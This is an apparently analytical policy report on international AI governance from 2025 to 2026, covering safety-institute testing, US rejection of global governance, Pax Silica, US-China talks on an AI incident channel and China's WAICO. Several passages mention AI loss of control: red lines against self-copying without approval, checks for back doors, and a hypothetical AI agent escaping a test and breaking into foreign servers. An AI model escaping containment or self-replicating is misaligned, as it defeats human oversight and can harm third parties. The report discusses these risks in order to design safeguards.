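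Individual scientists have had closer contact. Since 2023, researchers including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Governments could adopt such a rule quickly, but enforcing it would require a test for self-improvement that both sides trusted.

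On the American side, distrust is part of CAISI's job. It checks foreign models for back doors, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls those models "adversary" systems. CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models and later GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also leads the TRAINS Taskforce, which NIST says includes more than ten agencies. Staff who work with those agencies on classified tests would have to be very careful about what they told Chinese colleagues, even about unclassified work.

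Despite this, there is a good case for bringing China into the technical work before trying anything more ambitious. Countries can exchange published methods and test public models without sharing secrets, and several of China's best models are public. China would also bring expertise that the network lacks. The network's members have tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part, and the Canadian team warned that the context in which people grade the answers can invalidate a test.

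The stronger reason is that measurement has to come before verification. Suppose the United States and China agreed to restrict models above a certain level of hacking ability, then reported different scores for the same model. Each would need to know whether the other was cheating, had put less effort into the test or had made a mistake like the one in Singapore's first maths run. Three friendly institutes sorted out that mistake through weekly meetings and shared logs. The two rivals would be much better able to resolve their differences if they had already practised on something unimportant.

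The main objection to including China is that test methods can be useful to an attacker. Testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and the same techniques can make it better at hacking. Test questions also lose their value if developers train on them, which is why the network's guidance suggests keeping some of them private. Existing members might share less if China joined. The network could then lose more from its closest partners than it gained from China, especially if the United States reduced its role further.

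A second objection is that China might gain a say in the network's standards without revealing anything about its unreleased models. That is true, but the United States does not have to show the network its unreleased models either. China's membership at this level would not be a substitute for oversight of either country.

Splitting the work into two levels would deal with much of the first objection. China could join the exercises on public models and published benchmarks, while only allies took part in tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks. The San Francisco meeting, which included scientists from non-member governments, is a modest precedent. But Beijing might well refuse a junior place in a group that Washington uses to counter "authoritarian influence", particularly now that China is inviting other countries to join its own projects.

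The members could repeat the 2024 pilot with a Chinese institute as the fourth tester, on one American and one Chinese open-weight model. This would be cheap and require no security clearance or new law. If the scores differed, the testers would need to show one another their code and logs, and governments would learn whether Chinese and American institutes were willing to do that.

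## The US government's rejection of global AI governance

Since 2025, senior US officials have repeatedly rejected what they call "global governance" of AI. They have made clear that they will not accept control by an international authority, but have said much less about voluntary standards. The government does not object to all international work on AI, since the United States belongs to the institutes' network. Whether it could agree to lead the global body OpenAI wants depends on how much officials mean "global governance" to cover.

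### From the Action Plan to the General Assembly

The White House set out its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the chapter on diplomacy, the administration promised to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) quotes the administration's support for "likeminded nations working together" on AI that reflects their shared values. The administration objected that too many such efforts had pushed burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These objections left room for cooperation on other terms.

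Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was blunter at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as totally rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". According to the United Nations transcript, he wanted countries to rely instead on "dealmaking and diplomacy". The administration was still willing to use AI to check on weapons. The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) reported that Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier about an AI-powered verification system that might offer some protection from advanced weapons.

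The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech as firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy, but Axios (2025) pointed out that if AI caused a disaster, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with it.

Kratsios repeated the refusal in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit where Altman said the world might need something like an IAEA. "We totally reject global governance of AI", said Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that the world had abandoned nuclear power, a foundation for future abundance, out of fear, and should not do the same with AI. Given this view, he is unlikely to find the IAEA an attractive model.

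Even so, the United States signed the summit's non-binding Delhi Declaration, along with China, the European Union and many others. Brookings, an American think tank, called this noteworthy because the country had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. The administration is evidently willing to sign an AI document alongside China, at least when the document creates no authority over either country.

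The US also sent more senior representatives to the India AI Impact Summit than it had speak at the UN. Kratsios took two under secretaries and an ambassador to New Delhi, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). When the UN held its first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Strickland talked mostly about adoption and growth. According to an attendee's summary, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), she also said that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, and that governments should involve them in shaping standards.

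Trump rejected global AI governance most prominently on 22 September 2026, at the UN General Assembly. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and said the US Department of Justice would watch the technology instead. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for international cooperation at the Security Council the next day.

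### Growth, sovereignty and the lead over China

The administration's economic argument is that heavy regulation would slow a technology that, in Trump's words, will be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Kratsios added in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. His point about established companies has some merit, since a large developer can afford audits that would ruin a start-up. But OpenAI's plans have usually exempted smaller developers or less capable models, so the point applies less to those plans than to regulation in general.

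Growth also cannot explain why Washington rejects only international control. The administration does not oppose every restraint on AI, since it claims considerable power over AI companies at home. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in September, yet in the same post boasted of the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

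The administration's objection seems to be about sovereignty, since it accepts that national governments may regulate AI as they choose but rejects regulation by any body above them. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He accepted that rules protecting the public were necessary to earn its trust, and said the administration was working with legislators on a national framework.

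Officials distrust the UN in particular. Kratsios complained that its Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The distrust extends well beyond AI. Nextgov notes that Trump has also directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and cut funding for others. If a president agreed to set up an AI agency that depended on American money, as the IAEA does, its staff would still have to plan for a later president ending that funding.

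Trump sees the American lead over China as a reason not to accept limits, because the leading country has the most to lose from them, while Lehane wanted the United States to use that lead to write the rules. Lehane's argument is stronger if the lead is likely to shrink, because Washington could then get better terms now than later. In April 2026, CAISI estimated the lead at eight months, which is not much time to negotiate a treaty. If the United States expects to pull further ahead, it has less reason to hurry.

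These objections rest on a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. At the Security Council, Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's stance on global governance to its doubts that AI poses risks large enough to merit such rules. Someone who shares those doubts will see only drawbacks in a global agency, however well it is designed, though a serious accident might change their mind.

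### Does the refusal cover OpenAI's idea?

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, came closest to giving an official response on 1 June 2026, less than three weeks after Lehane's briefing. At the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said there was an ongoing discussion about coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and that the administration had not yet decided what to do. Nextgov does not connect his remarks to OpenAI, so they show the administration's general attitude rather than its response to the company's proposal.

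Lehane's idea was vague enough to include several different organisations, and the administration's statements bear on each of them differently:

| What the body would do | Would Washington accept it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods among friendly institutes | Yes | CAISI already takes part in the network |
| Publish voluntary technical standards written with industry | Probably | Strickland's remarks in Geneva; a US initiative on standards for AI agents |
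| Publish such standards with China as a member | Doubtful | The Action Plan's complaint about Chinese influence |
| Coordinate responses to cyberattacks and similar threats | Undecided in June 2026 | Helberg's remarks |
| Inspect laboratories or restrict models | No | Kratsios's two speeches and Trump's in 2026 |

A body that only published voluntary standards would not exercise the "centralized control" that Kratsios rejected. In New Delhi he announced a new American programme of this kind, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to help industry write open standards for AI agents. A US-led body doing similar work with allies would fit the policy. However, Kratsios also said that America did not want to impose global standards, and Nextgov summarises the policy as opposition to them. The body would therefore have to present its standards as optional for each country.

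Chinese membership is a much bigger obstacle. Nextgov reports that the White House does not want transnational organisations to have authority over standards that adversaries such as Russia and China can shape. American leadership would reduce that risk but not remove it, because China would have little reason to join a body whose standards it could not influence. The administration does not refuse to take part in international bodies alongside China, though, since its plan to counter Chinese influence in them depends on Americans taking part.

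Lehane's wording probably also hurt his case. Kratsios had rejected the phrase "global governance" three months earlier, and the comparison with the IAEA suggested inspectors. An American-led partnership for testing AI could have done the same early work under a name that officials had not already ruled out. It would still have been far from an IAEA, and a new name would not have made the administration any more willing to accept inspections.

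### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

While rejecting global governance, the administration has been building a coalition to secure the supply of semiconductors, rare earths and other things AI needs. The State Department launched the coalition, called Pax Silica, in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration.

At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in total. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* gives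 35 members, apparently by including every country that signed a different document at the same summit.

That document was the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States signed with 34 others. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is softer. The signatories "aim", "seek" and "aspire" to encourage innovation, private investment and joint work on energy, minerals and chips. They set no deadlines, create no secretariat and promise no money. They want AI to be "secure and trusted", but the statement does not contain the word "safety" or any plan to test models.

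Pax Silica itself has slightly more substance. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for funding and expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million. The money would pay for a platform that verifies the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds them through customs. The platform would start at Panama's ports and could later expand to other members.

Bean thinks such real-time tracking could also help the United States enforce its export controls on AI chips. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a related system that would let members verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Verification researchers want much the same information as a first step towards checking what developers train. A supply-chain pact could therefore end up building some of the equipment for an "IAEA for AI", even if nobody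 calls it governance. However, the Emirati system would cover only American chips, not Chinese ones. It is designed to reassure the exporter and would not show foreigners what American laboratories do at home.

Bean supports Pax Silica and considers it the best-placed group of its kind for keeping the United States ahead in technology. But he reports that critics find it unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, and he says it has produced few tangible results so far. Canada is not a member, although it has one of the more active institutes in the testing network. Washington has in effect chosen its partners for AI supply and AI testing separately, so Pax Silica could not simply take over the network's work.

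### Exporting American AI

Trump ordered the creation of an AI export programme in July 2025. It offers foreign governments and companies "full-stack" packages of AI technology, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Countries take part as customers or partners rather than as members, and their obligations depend on the deals they make.

In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios added several kinds of support. Through a National Champions Initiative, companies in partner countries can supply parts of the package. American development and export banks will help poorer countries pay, and a new branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers to help them use what they buy. He also reminded his Indian hosts that Trump had repealed the Biden administration's rule placing India in a second tier for AI exports. Lehane had wanted to adapt that rule in March 2025, so the administration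 had turned down one of OpenAI's plans for sorting the world into tiers well before OpenAI proposed a global body that included China.

The programme addresses security more than safety. Kratsios promised secure supply chains, encryption and a low risk of back doors, which protect the buyer's data and equipment. He did not offer to work with buyers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

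According to CSIS, the US export order's stated aim is worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American systems will tend to accept the technical rules built into them without negotiating. Exports could therefore spread standards faster than any treaty. But this approach gives buyers very little say in the rules, and it cannot bind China, which has its own systems to sell.

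| | Members by mid-2026 | What they must do | Does it address safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, plus affiliates | Nothing binding | Supply security only |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | The United States and 34 others | Nothing binding | No |
| AI export programme | None; it has customers and partners | Whatever each deal requires | Mainly data and equipment security |

### Control without an international body

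In June 2026 the administration showed that it could control access to AI worldwide without any of these arrangements. Export controls let the Commerce Department decide which American technologies may go to foreigners. On 12 June it used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Kratsios had said in February that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. A company with so many users abroad finds it hard to apply a rule about foreigners without affecting its whole business.

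Altman told the Senate in 2023 that controls with global effect did not necessarily need a world organisation. The Commerce Department's action supported his point, though probably not in a way he wanted. The department did in a day what an international agency might have needed months of meetings to agree on, and that speed would be valuable if a model posed an urgent danger.

The same speed worried people who wanted to sell American AI abroad. The models were still unavailable when delegations arrived in Washington for the Pax Silica summit. The Emirati newspaper The National included a section headed "Anthropic woes" in its report on the summit, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). On 1 July Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, published a Brookings article under a title describing the action as an embargo that "scorches" the administration's hopes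 of exporting American AI.

The criticism makes sense from a customer's position. Kratsios had promised buyers in New Delhi that American companies would build infrastructure for them and that "it's yours". A government can own a data centre and keep running an open-weight model on it whatever the US government decides. But American companies usually host the most advanced models themselves and can switch them off. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic before, and Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk, a designation rarely used against an American business. Foreign customers would therefore have had trouble judging whether the next interruption was about security or politics.

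The order was also limited as a safety measure because it could not reach Chinese developers and because export controls are of little use once a model's weights are public. An international agreement might address both problems, and it would give companies and customers some warning of what could trigger a restriction. But the administration would have to give up some freedom of action, and after June it knew how much it could do alone.

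### How allies have responded

Most allies have accepted the American offer without adopting the American view of governance. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), explains Japan's involvement as cooperation on economic security, which Tokyo considers very important. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June and less than two weeks later praised the UN dialogue in Geneva as "a unique moment" in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. A country can want a reliable supply of chips from Washington and still want international rules on how people use them.

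By September the disagreement was more open. Before the General Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg notes that neither the United States nor China, the two countries such rules would mainly concern, supported the call.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, responded to the rivalry by proposing that other countries depend less on either power. He told the Assembly that nobody wanted to be a great power's vassal, according to the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. Macron wanted countries to pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model. That would be expensive, and the group would start well behind the American companies. But no foreign government could withdraw the model, so the countries would gain a form of the sovereignty that Kratsios had recommended.

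## Talks between the US and Chinese governments

In September 2026, Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN General Assembly. Two days later he hosted Xi in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump evidently objects to global governance but not to direct talks with Beijing. By late November the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of incidents, but they had published no rules for AI models and no procedure for the warnings.

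### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

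The two governments also agreed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalls that the team seemed uninterested and its view was "far more laissez-faire". Asia Society blames the loss of the Geneva channel mainly on how the governments staffed it.

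### What the leaders agreed in Beijing

The release of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 changed minds in Washington. On 10 May, three days before Trump arrived in Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those the two countries already had in other areas. This was far less than the global body Lehane would later suggest.

China's foreign ministry said on 19 May, four days after the summit, that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Neither government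 mentioned a signed document on AI. The official texts do not support some outlets' later reports that the leaders had signed an AI safety pact, or other outlets' reports that there was no agreement on AI at all.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced the dialogue, and gave it more weight than the fact sheet did. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. China's announcement gave no subject for the talks. The leaders had therefore agreed to negotiate, but the protocol was only something the US hoped to achieve.

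### What each side wants

Beijing's interest in talks seems to come largely from fear of American hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on practices covering misuse, escalating cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it is likely to pursue safeguards and faster deployment at the same time.

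The Trump administration has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). OpenAI and others have complained that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. The administration also worries about what Chinese companies release. If they publish models trained this way, anyone can download them.

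Bessent's proposed protocol would therefore burden China more than the United States. American companies can usually cut off a suspicious user, but the developers of China's open-weight models cannot. To keep powerful models from criminals, Chinese companies would probably have to stop publishing models above some level of ability. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University seems to have had such demands in mind when she warned, in an essay the newsletter summarises, against using AI security as a blanket reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

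China could reasonably ask for something in return. Paul Triolo, also at the Asia Society Policy Institute, suggests in DigiChina's forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. This might mean letting Chinese hospitals or power companies use a restricted model to find flaws in their software. That would address Beijing's fear directly, but Washington would be hard to persuade because the same model could help attackers.

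Chips look like a weaker incentive for China than American officials once assumed. Washington has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200, but Lee writes that Beijing slowed earlier purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology. In November Bessent said Chinese orders were still scarce. Chinese AI companies want the computing power, but their government may prefer to go without it. An AI agency that traded technology for inspections, as the IAEA does, would therefore have less to offer China.

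Chinese specialists have mostly recommended starting small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework between the two countries unrealistic. In May she proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. In September she wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

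### The Washington summit

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took about 18. The first dialogue was held on the weekend of 19 September, during Bessent's trade talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the weekend to press for an incident channel.

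Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit that week. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the governments had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's one-page statement also included the channel and a November dialogue, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This time both governments included the agreement in their official accounts, which makes it firmer than anything from May.

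The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials went on saying "artificial intelligence".

The two governments did not define what counts as an incident. To do so, they would have to decide, for example, whether to include a model that escapes a test but does no damage, or a company's failure that affects no foreign system. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

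In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 cited someone involved in China's negotiations as saying that the September schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to discuss specific issues in November. The account suggested three: common risk grades, rules for reporting incidents, and the inclusion of AI in wider exchanges that would let more countries be heard. It wanted the reporting rules to specify deadlines, what information to share and what would happen if a government failed to report.

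Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks, but the new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. This has advantages, because Bessent and He meet often, have direct access to their presidents and can settle disputes that more junior officials would have to refer to their superiors. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable.

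But trade officials do not test AI models, and either government could suspend the AI talks to gain an advantage over tariffs or chips. Lehane had said in May that AI went beyond ordinary trade issues, and it is now part of the trade talks. It was also unclear who in Beijing was responsible. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the "competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

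### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan. He wanted the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover methods for testing models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The AI safety institutes also share test methods in their network, so Washington was prepared to discuss something close to the first stage of Lehane's idea with China in private. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

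On 16 November, at the start of the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. When a reporter asked Mao the same day about a new agreement between the United States and nine other countries on AI supply chains, she objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming "closed and exclusive small circles", according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

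Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which he considered a major achievement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies the agreement to "any military decisions" but then says that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target in it.

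The Chinese account supports Bessent only in part. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It attributes these calls to Xi alone, not to a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions. If the leaders agreed to what Bessent described, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat the agreement as Bessent's account of a conversation.

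It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account of the summit mentions a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Yonhap had suggested in September that the promised "next exchange" might be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the White House kept its promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which would have left little time to define an AI incident.

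Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to decide on tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start there to build trust. If they do, progress on AI could easily wait until 2027.

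### What a two-government channel can do

| | US-China incident channel | A body with powers like the IAEA's |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Whatever one government chooses to tell the other | Whatever members have agreed to report |
| Check | Nothing; each side relies on its own experts and spies | Inspectors compare reports with records and equipment |
| Enforce | Nothing | Publish a breach or suspend a member; the United States and China could veto UN sanctions |
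| Needed to start | Two contact offices and a definition of an incident | A treaty, a budget, staff and working methods of inspection |

Suppose an AI agent at an American company escapes from a test and breaks into servers in China. The company has to notice and tell the US government. Officials have to decide the incident is serious enough to report, and send a warning to the right office in Beijing. Chinese engineers can then use the details in the warning to find and isolate the affected machines. Just as importantly, Chinese leaders learn that the break-in was an accident before they decide how to respond.

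The channel is worth having for this case alone, because it would cost little and a warning within hours could prevent the kind of mistake Xiao fears. But a government that had launched a real attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side would have no agreed way to check. The other side could ask for the agent's logs, though those might reveal how the company's model works.

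Proposals for the channel differ on how strict it should be. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary system with no enforceable commitments, covering shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state. This division seems sensible, although in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether it is a hostile act by a state. 玉渊谭天 wanted consequences for a government that failed to report. Consequences would make the channel more useful if both governments accepted them, but a voluntary channel is much easier to agree on and could start sooner.

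Both governments would also need to use the channel when there is no emergency, since an office that has never exchanged a message may not answer quickly in one. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and of practical use to both sides. The two governments' dialogue has no published date for its next meeting, which is a poor start by that standard.

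Besides checking reports, a multilateral body could warn every country. Under the present plan, if an escaped AI agent spread from China to Brazil, the channel would carry the warning only to Washington, and Brazil would depend on one of the two governments to pass it on.

### From two governments to many

The channel could help prepare for a wider agreement. If the United States and China agreed on what counts as a serious incident, other countries could adopt the definition without debating it again. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes a similar route for nuclear weapons, extending the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, then bringing it into the United Nations. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to move the rest of the world towards an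 effective framework.

Cold War history offers limited support for the idea that talks between two rivals lead to a wider agreement. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but they signed the treaty because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, not because of the hotline. The closest equivalent in AI is Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The US and China could agree on that and then ask other countries to join, since a criminal group could otherwise get its model from a third country. But they would first have to settle the dispute over open-weight models.

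A successful channel might also give Washington less reason to accept a larger organisation, which it has opposed on principle, because it could already warn Beijing directly. Trump again spoke against global regulation of AI in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most likely extension is therefore a modest one, in which more governments join an agreement to report incidents, with no inspectors. Even this would not necessarily be the US-led arrangement that OpenAI wanted. Neither country leads the bilateral talks, which is probably one reason China takes part. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. She also opposes a closed club of a few technological powers.

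After the Washington summit, a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue meant that China had moved towards the American model of AI governance. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China would keep talking to the United States but that the UN should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China was also preparing its own organisation in Shanghai, so it did not need an American invitation to take part in a global body.

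## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Two months after Lehane suggested that China join an American-led AI body, China founded its own. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and by November it had 38 founding members. WAICO offers them training, open models and a part in harmonising technical standards. The official accounts do not suggest that it will inspect anyone, and China is the only known member with frontier labs. WAICO makes it easier for China to turn down an American invitation, but China cannot use it to find out what American companies are building.

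### From Xi's initiative to the signing

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, five months after Altman cited the IAEA in the Senate. The initiative supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. According to India's World, Beijing followed it a year later with a plan to equip developing countries with AI infrastructure and technical expertise.

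Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". Li also presented an action plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map for areas including safety and infrastructure. The full text, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says AI can be an international public good. The White House published its own AI Action Plan the same month.

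A few days later the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described an organisation with a technology-sharing platform, an "equity adjustment mechanism" and a "rapid response unit". Such a unit might have helped members deal with AI emergencies, but the Chinese government's accounts of the final agreement do not mention one.

Xi promoted the idea to the other leaders at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit. On 17 June 2026, CGTN (2026) still called the choice of Shanghai as headquarters tentative. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement in Shanghai a month later, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending.

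### What the agreement sets up

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement explicitly gives the organisation a role in global governance, which Washington refuses to give any international body.

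WAICO's two main organs will be a Council, which makes decisions and can grant observer status, and a Secretariat, which carries out those decisions, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. SESEC compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, an older group linked to the OECD's principles, but says WAICO is aimed at developing countries.

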